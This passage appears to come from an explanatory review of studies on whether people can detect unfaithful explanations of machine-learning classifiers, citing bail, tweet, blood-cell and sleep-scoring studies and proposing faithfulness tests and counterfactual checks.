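Machine learning practitioners work with probabilities, so clerks and patients may well find priors harder to understand. One remedy is to replace the prior log odds with a count, such as "10 of every 100 patients we see have flu". The interviews show where people have trouble, but they were not designed to measure whether the tool led to better decisions.

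### Can users tell when an explanation is unfaithful?

People can spot some unfaithful explanations. In the tweet study, explanations made of random words lowered participants' stated trust in the classifier with 76% accuracy, while explanations made of influential words did not. But a random "the" or "and" looks wrong to anyone, so participants may have been reacting to nonsense. Papenmeier and colleagues say that researchers still need to test explanations that make sense to people but don't describe the model.

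The bail study is such a test, and most of the students who saw rules without race and gender failed it. They couldn't have passed, because they didn't know how the classifier worked. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for keeping human judgement out of tests of faithfulness for this reason.

Expert knowledge helps users judge whether the stated reasons are good. The blood-cell experts could see that a dented nucleus was a sensible reason for uncertainty, but not whether it had caused the network's uncertainty. The sleep scorers rated the plausibility of the explanations they saw at 8.5 out of 10. Kraft and colleagues had warned that their explanation method might produce false patterns in some signals, and they saw this as a chance to find out whether scorers would notice. A high plausibility rating can't show whether they did, because a false pattern may also look plausible.

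If users can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, someone has to check before they see it. A hospital or court that buys a classifier could ask the supplier for the results of faithfulness tests on its own kind of cases, including the changes and tolerances used. It should not accept a survey of satisfied users instead. The supplier shouldn't be the only one to run the tests, because the misleading bail rules matched 98% of the classifier's answers and would have looked excellent on that measure alone.

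Users can do some checking themselves if the program lets them experiment. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six of the law students a tool for asking their own questions about the bail classifier, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six then trusted the classifier. Six people are too few to give a reliable percentage, but the tool could help because it let them ask about the features that the misleading explanation had left out.

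A more direct check is to change one fact and run the classifier again. The misleading rules imply that changing a defendant's race will never change the prediction, so a single defendant whose label changes would prove them wrong. A student could find one without knowing how the classifier works. The check is less useful when the suspect feature has no field of its own, as with the background of a photograph, or when users don't suspect anything and so never try it.
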